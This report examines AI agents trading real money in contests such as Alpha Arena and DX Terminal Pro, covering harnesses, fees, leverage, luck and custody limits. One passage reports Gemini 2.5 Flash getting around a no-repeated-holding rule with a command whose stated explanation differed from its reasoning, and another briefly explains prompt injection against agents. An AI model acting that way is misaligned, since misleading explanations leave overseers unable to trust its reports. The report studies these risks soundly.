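# AI agents competing for real money on live platforms: risks and governance

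## How AI agents come to compete for real money

In this report, an AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions, such as trades or payments, without a person approving each one. The language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude) only produces text. Once other software turns that text into orders at an exchange or moves in a card game, the program can win and lose money. Since late 2025, several companies have run public contests in which agents win and lose money by trading shares and cryptocurrencies, betting on football matches, playing poker, or writing software for cash prizes.

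The sums vary a lot. In Alpha Arena, the startup Nof1 gave leading models $10,000 each to trade with, while in DX Terminal Pro, 3,505 agents traded their users' cryptocurrency. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) write in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* that by mid-2026 such agents "routinely hold and move real money in public markets". Barton and his co-authors work for DXRG, the laboratory that ran DX Terminal Pro, so they have some interest in the practice looking normal. Most accounts in their later fleet used pretend money at live prices.

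Every agent has an owner, the person or firm that funds and instructs it. The platform is the organisation that runs the market or contest, sets its rules and pays out. One firm can be both owner and platform, as Nof1 was.

### From instruction to payment

A small contest in July 2026 clearly shows the mechanics because several firms split the work. Cryptoast's *Agents of Wall Street* (2026) reports that LI.FI, a company that routes cryptocurrency orders, gave five agents 1,000 USDC each and seven days to trade tokenised shares, which are digital tokens that track the shares of listed companies. USDC is a digital token that its issuer, Circle, aims to keep worth one US dollar.

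An agent's owner might tell it to earn as much as possible in a week. The harness, which is all the software around the model (prompts, memory, tools, checks and limits), combines that instruction with current prices, the account balance and any notes from earlier turns. The model reads this input and returns text, such as a request to buy 200 USDC worth of one share. No money moves until the harness converts that text into an order. LI.FI's agents did this through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to outside tools.

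The agent then pays from a wallet, a blockchain account controlled by whoever holds its secret key. In this contest, a firm called Swig supplied the wallets, and the payments ran on the Solana network. The key produces a signature that authorises the payment. The network checks the signature, but not whether the purchase was wise or whether the owner would have wanted it. Once the network accepts the transaction, the trade has settled onchain, which means that it is recorded on a public blockchain and normally nobody can reverse the payment. An agent that bought the wrong share can sell it at the going price, but if it sent tokens to the wrong address, the owner can get them back only if whoever holds the key to that address chooses to return them.

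By the fifth day all five agents had lost money. Losses ranged from 1.32 percent (about $13) for the agent running on Grok to 15.89 percent (about $159) for the one running on GPT.

A harness can limit such damage before the wallet signs a transaction. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which models bet on real events, each agent has an isolated $10,000 account and may put at most 15 percent of the account's value into one market. The software rejects any trade whose total, including fees, exceeds the balance. Agents cannot borrow or transfer money between accounts, and their only tools are the exchange's trading interface, web search and a place to keep notes. These limits don't improve an agent's forecasts, but they cap its losses at $10,000.

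The harness also influences what the agent does within those limits, probably more than most owners realise. Agents in the later DXRG fleet saw a short list of the market's biggest movers, including the top three gainers. They opened 290 positions in the third-ranked gainer and 160 in the fourth, which the list left out. After allowing for agents' general tendency to favour higher ranks, Barton and colleagues estimate that the cut-off alone made a 1.75-fold difference. The length of the list therefore affected where money went, without any instruction to the agents. Jay Azhang, who founded Nof1, goes further, saying in Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* that models have no chance in the markets without "a very sophisticated harness". Azhang and DXRG both build harnesses, so both may have an interest in stressing their importance, but the position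 counts are stronger evidence than Azhang's opinion.

Custody is control over funds, including the power to move or withdraw them, and an owner can give an agent only part of it. dev.fun, which runs poker and prediction contests for agents, keeps the agent's wallet "closed-loop" and sends prizes to a separate wallet that the owner chooses. An agent that plays badly or falls for a trick can still waste its entry money, but its winnings are in the other wallet.

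Agents can be tricked because they act on what they read. Prompt injection means planting text where an agent will read it, so that the agent follows an outsider's instructions. To enter Colosseum's *Agent Hackathon*, a software-building contest, an agent reads an instruction file on the organiser's website. The file covers how to register, build and submit, and includes a step for giving a claim link to "your human". This file is legitimate, but a stranger's web page also reaches the model as text, and language models do not reliably distinguish a stranger's instructions from the organiser's.

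### Whose money is at stake

When a sponsor puts up the capital, the entrants have little to lose. The Arbitrum Foundation, the organization behind the Arbitrum blockchain, gave five teams' agents $10,000 each to compete in *Agent Arena*, which ran from 12 May to 11 June, apparently in 2025. Teams kept all the returns, and the team with the highest return also won $50,000. The published rules don't require teams to repay losses, so the foundation presumably covered them. In exchange, it got publicity for its network.

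This arrangement rewards gambling. A bet that turns $10,000 into $30,000 one time in five and otherwise loses everything leaves $6,000 on average, a loss of $4,000. But the team gains $20,000 if the bet succeeds and loses nothing if it fails, so it comes out $4,000 ahead on average, before counting the prize. The prize makes the gamble more attractive because second place gets none of it. Spectators could also bet on the outcome, so a team could profit by losing on purpose. The foundation banned teams from manipulating prices and from colluding with each other or with those bettors.

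Users who deposit their own money bear the losses and keep any gains. DXRG (2026) warned in its launch announcement for DX Terminal Pro, "You could lose everything you deposit." *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), the laboratory's earlier paper, says participants knew that the event was experimental and their capital was at risk, though this is an operator describing its own customers. The platform also stored users' settings publicly onchain, which leaves a record of what each user asked for.

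A platform that charges for each trade earns money whether or not its users do. In Senpi's *Arena Competition*, a weekly contest that started on 25 March 2026, agents trade user funds and compete for prizes. Senpi puts 25 percent of trading fees into a pool and divides it among the top five agents by return on equity. To qualify, an agent must trade at least $25,000 a week in face value. An agent with a $1,000 account must therefore trade 25 times the account's size each week, even if it finds few good trades. Owners of agents ranked sixth or lower still pay the fees but receive no prize. Senpi says it checks for wash trading (dealing with oneself to inflate volume) and verifies winners' identities.

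How much money entrants risk in a prize competition depends on who funds the pool. Colosseum offered $100,000 in USDC that did not come from entrants, so they risked only effort and computing costs. Its terms made the prizes discretionary and disclaimed responsibility for "agent behavior". When entry fees fund the pool, the losers pay the winners. dev.fun describes its fee as a "sybil filter". In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many participants to gain votes, prizes or reputation, and a fee makes each extra identity cost money. Invite codes can cover the fee, which weakens the filter, but dev.fun also withholds payouts from agents that one operator coordinates and from agents that no one has claimed through an X account.

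Some platforms also take a cut of each pot, called a rake. With a 5 percent rake, the winner of a $100 poker pot receives $95, so equally skilled agents playing one another lose money on average. In dev.fun's card-game contest, the pot consists of credits that cost a dollar each. Players can spend them on packs of collectible cards but can't exchange them for cash.

The owner also pays to run the model, unless someone else agrees to. *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026), an article about a contest platform called Ante, reports that some agents appear to spend more on computing than they could recover in rewards. The estimate uses retail prices, but an owner with a flat-rate subscription may pay almost nothing for one more round.

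### The kinds of platform

Trading contests are the most familiar kind. Digital Quant 2026, one of the larger ones by stated capital, has human teams and agents trading side by side. MPost's *Digital Quant 2026 Launches Groundbreaking AI-Powered Cross-Asset Trading Championship* (2026) takes its figures from the official leaderboard. MPost's *‘Human vs. OpenClaw Chaos Mode’ Debuts At Digital Quant 2026* describes agents that are given "high-level objectives" and devise their own strategies for managing account capital.

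A prediction market sells contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. If a contract pays $1 when a team wins and trades at 60 cents, the price implies around a 60 percent chance of a win. *Turning Probability into Assets* (0xjacobzhao, 2026) therefore treats the price as a collective judgement of probability. An agent profits, before fees, if its estimates are more accurate than the price. Polymarket is a large market of this kind, and several contests run on it. *SpoonOS Arena pits eight LLMs against each other* (Neo News Today) describes a contest in which eight models bet on the World Cup from accounts with public addresses, so outsiders can check the results. PredIQt ranks agents by their onchain performance, according to *PredIQt puts AI swarms to the test in live prediction markets* (MEXC, 2026), which describes it in the company's own terms.

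The online casino Realbet opened its poker tables to agents in March 2026 and called itself the first to let humans and agents play with real money. MEXC's *AI Agents Are Playing Poker for Real Money on Realbet.io* (2026) also reports that Realbet was selling a token at the time, which gives holders a share of the casino's revenue if they lock up their tokens and vote. With two days left in the sale, Realbet had raised 3,757 of the 1,555,552 USDC it hoped for. It promoted itself with its own figures, best treated as advertising, that bots make up 3.7 percent of Polymarket's users and 37.4 percent of its volume.

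Hackathons pay agents for software rather than trades. Colosseum used a panel of judges for its hackathon. In the USDC hackathon on Moltbook, a social network for agents, the agents voted on $30,000 in prizes. At Systemind's *Shared OS Hackathon*, agents rank one another's products and buy them with network credits. General arenas such as Arena42 and Ante let people connect any agent.

| Kind | Platform and date | Stakes | Only the platform's claim |
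|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Agents of Wall Street, seven days from 15 July 2026 | 1,000 USDC for each of five agents | The stakes, which LI.FI announced (Cryptoast) |
| Trading | Digital Quant 2026, over 60 days from 30 March 2026 | About 6.1 million in USDT, another dollar token, across 27 teams | Capital and returns (MPost) |
| Prediction | PredIQt, from 8 January 2026 | Live trades on Polymarket | The ranking of agents (MEXC) |
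| Prediction | SpoonOS Arena, 2026 World Cup | Eight models' Polymarket accounts | How SpoonOS chose the eight (Neo News Today) |
| Poker and casino | Realbet, March 2026 | Forced bets up to $25/$50 a hand; 5 percent rake | "First platform in the world" (MEXC) |
| Poker and casino | dev.fun Arena, in seasons | About $3 for each paid benchmark run | A $50,000 prize pool (dev.fun) |
| Hackathon | Colosseum, 2–13 February 2026 | $100,000 in USDC | That agents wrote all the code (Colosseum) |
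| Hackathon | Shared OS, 9–11 September 2026 | $5,500 | That agents alone decide the prizes (Systemind) |
| General arena | Arena42, May 2026 | A $5,000 bounty | More than 19,000 agents and "real USDC payouts" |
| General arena | Ante, July 2026 | Rewards for each round | More than 71,000 registered identities (*Beyond Static Benchmarks*) |

Agent counts deserve particular suspicion because, as Ante's own article acknowledges, one operator may run many agents, and a registered identity need not correspond to a separate developer or model. Claims that the money is real also need checking. x402 Arena's *Autonomous Agents, Real Money* advertises ten agents competing for "Real USDC on Base Sepolia", but Base Sepolia is a test network whose tokens have no market value, and the site's counter showed revenue of $0.00.

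Contest winners are also poor evidence. Bloomberg reports that the blog Flat Circle tracked 11 market contests and found at least one profitable model in each, but the median model made money in only two. With enough entrants, at least one will usually finish ahead, and platforms have reason to advertise that result.

### One agent, 200 credits

Arena42 also calls itself Agent Arena, but it is a different venture from Arbitrum's contest. Its founder presented it as a place for agents to "earn trust through results". *I deployed an AI agent to chase a $5,000 bounty* (2026), a post on a forum for small software businesses, describes a developer's trial of the platform in May 2026. The developer reports giving an agent 200 credits, no guardrails and one instruction: "Maximize your position on the credit leaderboard."

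Seventeen hours later, the agent had entered 22 competitions and spent 194 credits, nearly nine per competition. It won none of them, placing third at best, and earned $0. During that time it joined a dating show, was eliminated from a game of Werewolf (a party game of hidden roles) and posted philosophy.

The instruction was about rank, not profit, and it set no spending limit or stopping point. That explains what happened at least as well as the developer's explanation that real stakes bring out "emergent chaos". A rule in the harness that capped spending at 50 credits would have ended the run with 150 left, without requiring a smarter model.

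The post is weak evidence because it describes one run by one owner, with nothing to compare it to. It gives no dollar value for a credit, so the loss may have been trivial. It also serves as an advertisement for Arena42 and includes an unsupported count of 19,484 agents.

Loss of funds becomes a serious concern, however, when an agent trades with a user's savings instead of the credits. It raises the questions of how money leaves an agent's account, whether through bad trades, fees, theft or a careless transfer, and which limits would have prevented the loss. Leaderboards and prizes raise the question of when competition rewards an agent for deception or for rule exploitation, which means gaining under a contest's scoring or payout rules in a way its organiser did not intend. Because no person approves each action, oversight also requires deciding who can stop an agent, who is responsible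 for what it has done, and what a platform should be required to check before admitting one.

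## Alpha Arena: language models trading with $10,000 each

Alpha Arena is probably the best-known test of whether language models can trade at a profit, and most of the models in it have lost money. In season 1, which Nof1 ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025, six models traded cryptocurrencies. In season 1.5, which began on 20 November, eight models traded US technology stocks. Nof1 supplied the capital, so no customer lost money. But Nof1 also wrote the rules, published the results and hopes to sell trading agents to the public, so it has a stake in how people explain the losses.

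### What the models saw and what they could do

*Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, which Nof1 published during season 1, describes the design. The entrants were two Chinese models (DeepSeek v3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4). Every two or three minutes, the harness sent each model a set of rules, recent prices and volumes for six cryptocurrencies, indicators calculated from that data, and the model's own balance and open positions. The models received no news, had no tools, and had no record of their past decisions except their open positions and the exit plans attached to them.

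The goal was to maximise profit. Each prompt included the model's Sharpe ratio (return above a safe rate, divided by how much returns vary), which Nof1 hoped would restrain risky behaviour. A model could bet on a price rise (go long), bet on a fall (go short), hold, or close a position. It chose the size and leverage of its bets. It also had to give a confidence score between 0 and 1, a price at which to take profits, and a price at which to cut losses (a stop-loss).

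The models traded perpetual futures on the Hyperliquid exchange. These contracts follow a coin's price and never expire. A trader deposits only part of a position's face value. This deposit is the margin, and leverage is the face value divided by the margin. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese-language review of both seasons, reports a leverage limit of 20 times in season 1.

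One of Claude's trades, which Nof1 published in full, shows how 20 times leverage works. On 19 October, Claude had $10,259 in its account and bought contracts on 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026. The position had a face value of about $67,000 and needed a margin of about $3,350. A 5 percent fall in bitcoin would have wiped out that margin, but an exchange closes the position by force while some margin remains, which traders call liquidation. The liquidation price was $103,972, 3.75 percent below the purchase price, and reaching it would have cost Claude about $2,500, a quarter of the account. Claude's stop-loss at $106,361 would have limited the loss to about $1,000 if the order went through at that price.

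Bitcoin rose instead, and almost 16 hours later the price crossed Claude's target of $111,000 and triggered an automatic sale, for a gain of about $1,840 before fees. A 2.75 percent rise in bitcoin had added 18 percent to the account. Just before the sale, Claude also held positions in two other coins, and the three positions together had a face value of about $91,000 on an account worth $12,296. A 1 percent fall in all three prices would have cost 7.4 percent of the account.

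### Season 1: two models made money

Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* and ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* agree on the two models that finished ahead but differ on the four that lost. The balances under Protos are the $10,000 stake plus the reported profit or minus the reported loss.

| Model | Final balance, Protos | Final balance, ForkLog |
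|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,232 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | $4,126 |

ForkLog took its list from Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, and noted that the contest's website showed worse figures. Sina's percentages match those in Protos. Neither outlet explains the gap, but the losing models may have had open positions that changed in value between two readings. The gap changes the order of Grok and Gemini but hardly affects the total. The six accounts together lost 28 percent on one set of figures and just under 30 percent on the other.

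The end date mattered far more. On 27 October, two Chinese models, Qwen and DeepSeek, had both doubled their money. A week later, Qwen's gain was down to 22 percent and DeepSeek's to 5 percent. If Nof1 had planned a ten-day contest, people would probably remember it for the doubling.

The blog post *Zero alpha* (magnusross, 2025) compared that peak with simulated random trades in the same coins, with similar leverage and frequency. About 10 percent of the random runs did as well as the best model had done by then, and the models' final results looked no better than random. If anything, the 10 percent figure favors the models, because it compares the best of six entrants with single random runs. If six independent random traders each have a 10 percent chance of such a gain, the chance that at least one achieves it is 47 percent. The models weren't independent, since they all traded the same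 six coins, which lowers that figure somewhat.

### Season 1.5: four contests at once

For season 1.5, Nof1 gave eight models $10,000 in each of four parallel contests, or $320,000 in all, according to ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025). The models traded contracts that follow the Nasdaq-100 index and six companies, including Tesla, Nvidia and Microsoft. The four contests used different instructions:

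- New Baseline had an updated prompt and no special restrictions.
- Monk Mode stressed protecting capital and trading less.
- Situational Awareness showed each model its rivals' results.
- Max Leverage pushed leverage up. Sina describes this as lifting the limit, while Lu and Wang, in *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, describe fixed leverage of 20 times on the index and 10 times on the shares.

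Lu and Wang's paper is a weak source because it's a school project that draws on Nof1's website, but it contains details the press left out. For example, the goal in Situational Awareness was to finish first, not to grow the account over time.

The models lost about a third of the capital, or more than $100,000. Bloomberg reported that 6 of the 32 results were profitable. A general fall in shares doesn't explain the losses, because the S&P 500, a broad index of US shares, rose about 3 percent between 19 November and 3 December, based on prices in Lu and Wang's tables.

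Still, 6 out of 32 is weaker evidence of bad judgement than it looks, because heavy leverage produces many losers even when the odds are fair. For example, a $10,000 account might be bet on two coin tosses, each of which adds or removes half the current balance. The four equally likely results are $22,500, $7,500, $7,500 and $2,500. The average is $10,000, yet three of the four results are losses. The coin tosses can't explain the average loss of a third, though, since fair bets leave the average where it started. Fees account for some of that loss, and poor or unlucky choices for the rest.

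The best performer was Grok 4.20, a newer version of Grok. Sina reports that it gained 34.59 percent in Situational Awareness and 12.11 percent over all four contests, so it averaged under 5 percent in the other three. Grok 4.20 made 158 trades in Situational Awareness, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt, or roughly 100 a day.

### Newer contests

Season 2 hadn't started when Sina's review appeared. Other organisers have run similar contests in the meantime, usually with less money.

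LI.FI, the order-routing company behind July's *Agents of Wall Street*, had already held a contest called Agentic Quant Wars, which gave five models $1,000 each and seven days to trade cryptocurrencies. LI.FI's *We let 5 LLMs trade crypto autonomously, and the result shocked us* reports that Gemini won and Claude came last, down 11.75 percent after 38 trades. LI.FI's own results don't support its claim of a "near-perfect negative correlation" between trading and returns, and they show little pattern once Claude is excluded. Grok made only two trades and came third, behind MiniMax with eight. MiniMax had attempted 93 trades, but 85 failed for technical reasons. Almost all the failures were attempts to sell ether, which kept rising, so MiniMax owed its second place to a software fault.

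The July contest dropped leverage. On the fifth day, its five agents were down 6.6 percent on average. Cryptoast listed Grok first, followed by Gemini at −3.72 percent, Claude at −4.28 percent, GLM at −7.62 percent and GPT last. GPT had lost nearly 16 percent, which is large for an account that couldn't borrow.

HKU Business School has less commercial interest in such results than a company would. Its *Testing AI in the Real World* reports six weeks of live trading in which Qwen gained nearly 10 percent and DeepSeek, which had come second in Nof1's first season, lost 15.1 percent. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini each made more than 1,000 trades, and the researchers concluded that more trading didn't necessarily bring better returns.

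The broadest evidence is still Flat Circle's tally of 11 market arenas, only two of which had a profitable median model. Every arena had at least one profitable model, but this isn't evidence of skill, because if eight traders each have an even chance of a profit, at least one makes money 99.6 percent of the time. If each arena's median had an even chance of being positive, two or fewer of the 11 would be positive only about 3 percent of the time. The arenas overlap in time and assets, so the true odds are less extreme, but the tally suggests that a typical model loses money.

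Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, nevertheless considers most of these experiments too short and noisy for firm conclusions. Alexander Izydorczyk, who used to run data science at the hedge fund Coatue, argues in *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It* that results so far are "indistinguishable from random". He also argues that anyone with a working system would earn more by keeping quiet, so public results may leave out the successful systems. Public contests can therefore show that a general-purpose model with a simple harness tends to lose, but not that nobody has built an agent that wins.

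### How the money went

Overtrading is the usual explanation for the losses, and the frequency of the harness's calls helps explain it. A call every two or three minutes for 16 days gives a model roughly 8,000 to 12,000 chances to trade, and almost every time the right choice is to do nothing. Even Gemini, the most active model in season 1, made only 238 trades, so it must have held its position or stayed out of the market on the vast majority of calls. A person who checked prices once a day would have far fewer chances to make a needless trade.

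The exchange charges a fee on each trade, based on the face value of the position rather than the margin. At 20 times leverage, a 0.05 percent fee would equal 1 percent of the margin to open the position and another 1 percent to close it. In early test runs, Nof1 found that agents took quick, tiny profits that the fees erased. It responded by requiring exit plans, introducing leverage and encouraging fewer, larger positions.

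That reduced the number of trades, but not necessarily the fees. Qwen made only 43 trades in season 1 but paid $1,654 in fees, more than any other model and about $38 per trade. Gemini made 238 trades and paid $1,331, or less than $6 per trade. The number of trades is a poor measure of overtrading when one position can be many times the size of another. Fees also made up less than a quarter of Gemini's $5,671 loss, and the rest came from bad positions.

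Position sizing, or how much to stake on each bet, may be the more serious weakness. Nof1 based position sizes partly on each model's own confidence score, but observed that these scores seemed unrelated to how well the models traded. Qwen routinely reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest. If confidence doesn't predict success, staking more on confident bets adds risk without raising the expected return. Qwen took the largest positions in Nof1's tests and then won season 1, though it could easily have lost.

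Elm Wealth's *Do AIs Make Good Traders?* (2026) tested sizing more directly, with a game in which players glimpse future news and decide how much to bet. The investment firm told the models to play as a typical wealthy, middle-aged American whose entire financial wealth was at stake, and they took far more risk than such a person should. Many of the human players also bet too much. Claude and ChatGPT still made money, and Claude finished with more wealth than human players in 76 percent of sessions. But final wealth is a poor measure of sizing, because a player who bets recklessly on good information will often finish ahead of one who bets sensibly.

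Different models trade very differently under the same instructions. In Nof1's tests, Claude rarely went short, while Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini often did. Azhang calls these differences "personalities". Later results make such claims hard to accept, because Qwen made 43 trades in one season and 1,418 in a single contest of the next. The market, the prompt and the data had all changed, and any of them might be responsible. In testing, even small details of the prompt affected how the models behaved. Nof1 at first listed prices from newest to oldest and told the models so, but several still read them in the opposite order and mistook the direction of the market. Models also behaved inconsistently when a prompt alternated between "free collateral" and "available cash". An owner who has watched an agent trade cautiously for a month therefore can't count on it to stay cautious after a software update.

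In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash exploited a temporary Nof1 rule that barred the agent from holding more than three times in a row. The model's reasoning included a complaint about the limit. It then issued a command to set a new trading plan, gave a neutral explanation for it, and went back to holding. No money was at stake in the manoeuvre, and holding may well have been the better choice. But the explanation differed from the model's reasoning, so an overseer who read only the explanation would not have known why the agent issued the command.

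### Would a better harness help?

Azhang argues that the models did poorly because they never had a fair chance. After season 1, he said that language models handle long series of numbers badly and that Nof1 had given them only numbers. They might do better with more data, better tools and more time to reason.

*When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents a live benchmark that compares agent designs across several markets, with different language models inside each design. AI Street's *Benchmarking AI Agents in Live Markets* reports that in early results the design mattered more than the model. Models do better on narrower tasks. At Intelligent Alpha, which runs a fund using language models, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68 percent of the time in the last quarter of 2025, on the firm's own benchmark.

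However, most of the agents in Qian and colleagues' benchmark still struggled to beat buying an asset and holding it. Nof1 has also already tried a richer harness. According to Lu and Wang, the New Baseline prompt in season 1.5 added news, company fundamentals and other data, and the models lost slightly more across the whole season than in season 1. The markets and some of the models were different, so this result doesn't refute Azhang's view, but it gives it little support.

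DeepSeek's results show how hard it is to tell from single runs whether cautious instructions help. Lu and Wang found that it lost $5,053 under the New Baseline prompt and gained $730 in Monk Mode, counting some days after the official finish. The difference of nearly $5,800 could reflect better rules or a few lucky positions. DeepSeek paid more in fees in Monk Mode ($1,923 against $1,305), even though the cautious instructions were supposed to make it trade less.

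Nof1 also benefits from the view that ordinary models need help. SUI Group, which co-led a $15 million investment in the company in May 2026, said the losses "validated" Nof1's thesis that models need purpose-built training and infrastructure. Nof1 plans to supply both through a consumer platform after season 2. The next season will reportedly feature Nof1's own models, along with web search and longer reasoning. If those models make money, it will be hard to tell whether the harness, the models themselves or the market was responsible. Sina reports plans for longer contests and comparisons with buying and holding, which would help answer that question more than another leaderboard would.

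### Luck and the reward for finishing first

The trader who tops the leaderboard in a short contest may have won by luck alone. Suppose eight traders have no skill, and their returns follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 percent, so about two-thirds of returns fall between −10 and +10 percent. The best of the eight returns is, on average, 1.42 standard deviations above zero, or about 14 percent, and there is a 75 percent chance that it is at least 10 percent.

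Leverage widens the spread of returns, which makes a lucky winner look more skilled. If returns have a standard deviation of 40 percent, the winner gains 57 percent on average. The six final returns in season 1 had a standard deviation of about 35 percent. If returns in each contest of season 1.5 were spread as widely around an average loss of a third, the luckiest of eight models would match Grok 4.20's 34.59 percent return in slightly fewer than one in five contests.

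Now suppose that seven of the traders keep a standard deviation of 10 percent and the eighth raises its own to 40 percent, still with an average return of zero. The risky trader's return is then 40*z* percent, where *z* is a draw from the standard bell curve. Any one cautious rival finishes below it with probability Φ(4*z*), where Φ(*x*) is the share of the bell curve below *x*, and all seven do with probability Φ(4*z*)⁷. Averaging this over every possible *z* shows that the risky trader finishes first about 37 percent of the time, and each cautious one about 9 percent. If all eight took the same risk, each would have a 12.5 percent chance.

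The extra risk has not raised the average return. The risky trader gains about 40 percent on average when it wins and loses about 24 percent when it doesn't, and overall these cancel out. It also finishes last 37 percent of the time. A winner-takes-all prize doesn't penalize losses or last-place finishes, so an owner who wants the prize has reason to choose the risky trader, especially if a sponsor covers the losses.

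Rivals have a reason to take the same high risk. If seven of the eight traders take it, the one that stays cautious wins only about 1.5 percent of the time. Once all eight have switched, each is back to a 12.5 percent chance of winning, but every account now has about a 16 percent chance of losing more than 40 percent of its money. Nof1 announced no prize for the models' makers that would create this pressure directly, but outsiders did bet on the result. Struct's *Will xAI's Grok 4 win the Alpha Arena Season 1.5 competition?* shows a betting market that paid out on the highest account value, regardless of how much risk the model had taken.

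The incentive is strongest for a trader who has fallen behind. Suppose an agent is 15 percentage points behind a leader that has sold everything and stopped trading. If the agent's remaining return has a standard deviation of 5 points, it catches up about once in 700 tries. If the standard deviation is 20 points, it catches up 23 percent of the time. An agent that can see the rankings and has been told to finish first has the information it needs to work this out.

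Economists have looked for the same behaviour in fund managers, who attract new customers by ranking well at the end of the year. *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (Brown, Harlow and Starks, 1996) studied 334 US growth funds from 1976 to 1991 and found that funds behind at mid-year raised their risk in the second half more than funds that were ahead. *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Busse, 2001) found no such effect in daily returns and attributed the earlier finding to errors in measuring risk from monthly data. The evidence that managers act on this incentive is therefore mixed, and there is even less evidence about agents. Grok 4.20 did best in the contest that showed it the rankings, but each model ran only once, so it is impossible to tell whether the rankings changed what it did.

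An organiser can remove much of the incentive by dividing each return by its variability, as the Sharpe ratio does. In the example of the eight traders, this would return the risky trader's chance of winning to 12.5 percent, although the luckiest trader would still win. When LI.FI announced *Agents of Wall Street*, it promised to judge agents on risk-adjusted return, but the standings that Cryptoast published ranked them by plain profit and loss. A week is also too short to measure risk well. An agent whose strategy earns a little every day and loses heavily once a year will usually look safe and profitable in a seven-day contest.

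## DX Terminal Pro: 3,505 agents trading their users' money

DX Terminal Pro ran from 24 February to 17 March 2026 as a closed market where no person could place an order directly. DXRG counted about $20 million in trading volume from the 3,505 agents. Users bore their agents' losses, unlike in Alpha Arena, where Nof1 had covered them.

Most of the evidence comes from DXRG, chiefly from its paper *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*. DXRG wrote the agents' prompt and chose what to measure. It is adapting the same methods to other markets, so it benefits if readers believe the methods work. Outsiders can check the trades on Base, a blockchain built on Ethereum, but they can't easily check the tests DXRG ran before launch.

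### A market with one survivor

The agents traded 12 memecoins with names such as FEET and POOPCOIN. Memecoins are tokens with no business behind them and a price that depends on attention. Users funded their agents with ether, Ethereum's currency. Two days after the start, DXRG announced that more than 1,500 people had deposited $6.1 million. Entry also required a collectible token from the company's earlier simulation, and the cheapest one in OpenSea's *DX Terminal Pro* listing cost 0.0128 ether. Each wallet could have only one agent, but one person can open several wallets, so the 3,505 agents may have had fewer than 3,505 owners.

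Agents traded with pools rather than directly with one another. Each memecoin had a pool containing ether and a supply of the coin, and an agent bought by paying ether into the pool and taking coins out. In the simplest kind of pool, the product of the two amounts stays constant. If a pool holds 100 ether and an agent spends 10, the ether reserve grows by a factor of 1.1, the coin reserve shrinks by the same factor, and the price rises by 21 percent. An agent that buys after many others therefore pays more per coin than the first buyer did.

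The event also eliminated the memecoin with the lowest market value at set intervals, which DXRG called "reaping". The ether left in its pool went towards buying the leading memecoin, and holders of the eliminated one received some of the leader as compensation. DXRG's launch announcement (2026) scheduled reaping for days 7 to 19, and reducing 12 memecoins to one in that time takes 11 eliminations, or nearly one a day. The last remaining memecoin then opened to public trading.

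This rule gives agents a sensible reason to buy whatever memecoin the others are buying, even if they see no other merit in it. A coin that many agents hold is less likely to drop out and more likely to receive the ether from pools that close.

### Guidance and enforced limits

Every agent ran on the same language model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. The harness called the model 12 to 15 times an hour for each agent, supplying market data, the account's holdings, the owner's instructions and a list of recent decisions. Each time, the model had to buy, sell or record an observation without trading. DXRG's paper reports 7.5 million calls and about 300,000 onchain actions, so agents did nothing in roughly 96 percent of calls.

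Owners steered their agents with five sliders and strategies written in plain language. skills.sh's *DX Terminal Pro*, the instruction file for a tool that lets other AI assistants manage an account, lists the permitted settings. An owner could keep up to eight strategies active at once, each with a priority and an expiry date. But the sliders and strategies only changed the text the model read. If the model misunderstood them, there might not be anything outside the model to stop the resulting trade.

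Separate software applied the hard limits. It checked each proposed trade against the owner's cap on trade size, the account balance and a list of permitted tokens. It also enforced a slippage tolerance, which limits how much the price may worsen between the agent's decision and the trade's execution.

| Control | Permitted setting | What happens if the model ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Sliders for activity, risk, trade size, holding time and diversification | 1 to 5 | The trade can still go through |
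| Strategy text | Up to 8 strategies of 1,024 characters | The trade can still go through |
| Cap on each trade | 5 to 100 percent of the account's ether | The software blocks the trade |
| Slippage tolerance | 0.1 to 50 percent | The software blocks the trade |
| Agent's permissions | Swaps only | The blockchain contract blocks the transaction |

The sliders worked fairly well on average. Agents on the highest activity setting traded on 16.8 percent of calls, compared with 2.8 percent on the lowest. Agents on the largest trade size setting spent about 95 percent of their available ether at a time, while those on the smallest spent about 2 percent. The sliders for holding time and diversification made less difference, partly because DXRG's safety rules affected the same decisions. Despite these averages, an individual agent may not have followed its owner's settings on a given call.

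The hard limits were dependable but narrow. With a cap of 50 percent per trade, three purchases in a row could put 87.5 percent of the account's ether into memecoins. Even at the lowest cap of 5 percent, 14 purchases could commit more than half. One sample strategy in skills.sh includes an instruction to keep 20 percent of the agent's ether idle, but no setting enforced that. An owner who needed that 20 percent would have had to keep it out of the account.

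DXRG held each user's money in a vault, a blockchain contract that limited what the agent could do. The agent could swap tokens in the event's pools, but it couldn't withdraw funds, change its owner's settings, transfer ownership or use other contracts. This is much safer than giving an agent full control of a wallet, because an agent that makes a mistake or is tricked can't send the money to a stranger. The agents also had little exposure to tricks, since their tools didn't let them browse the web.

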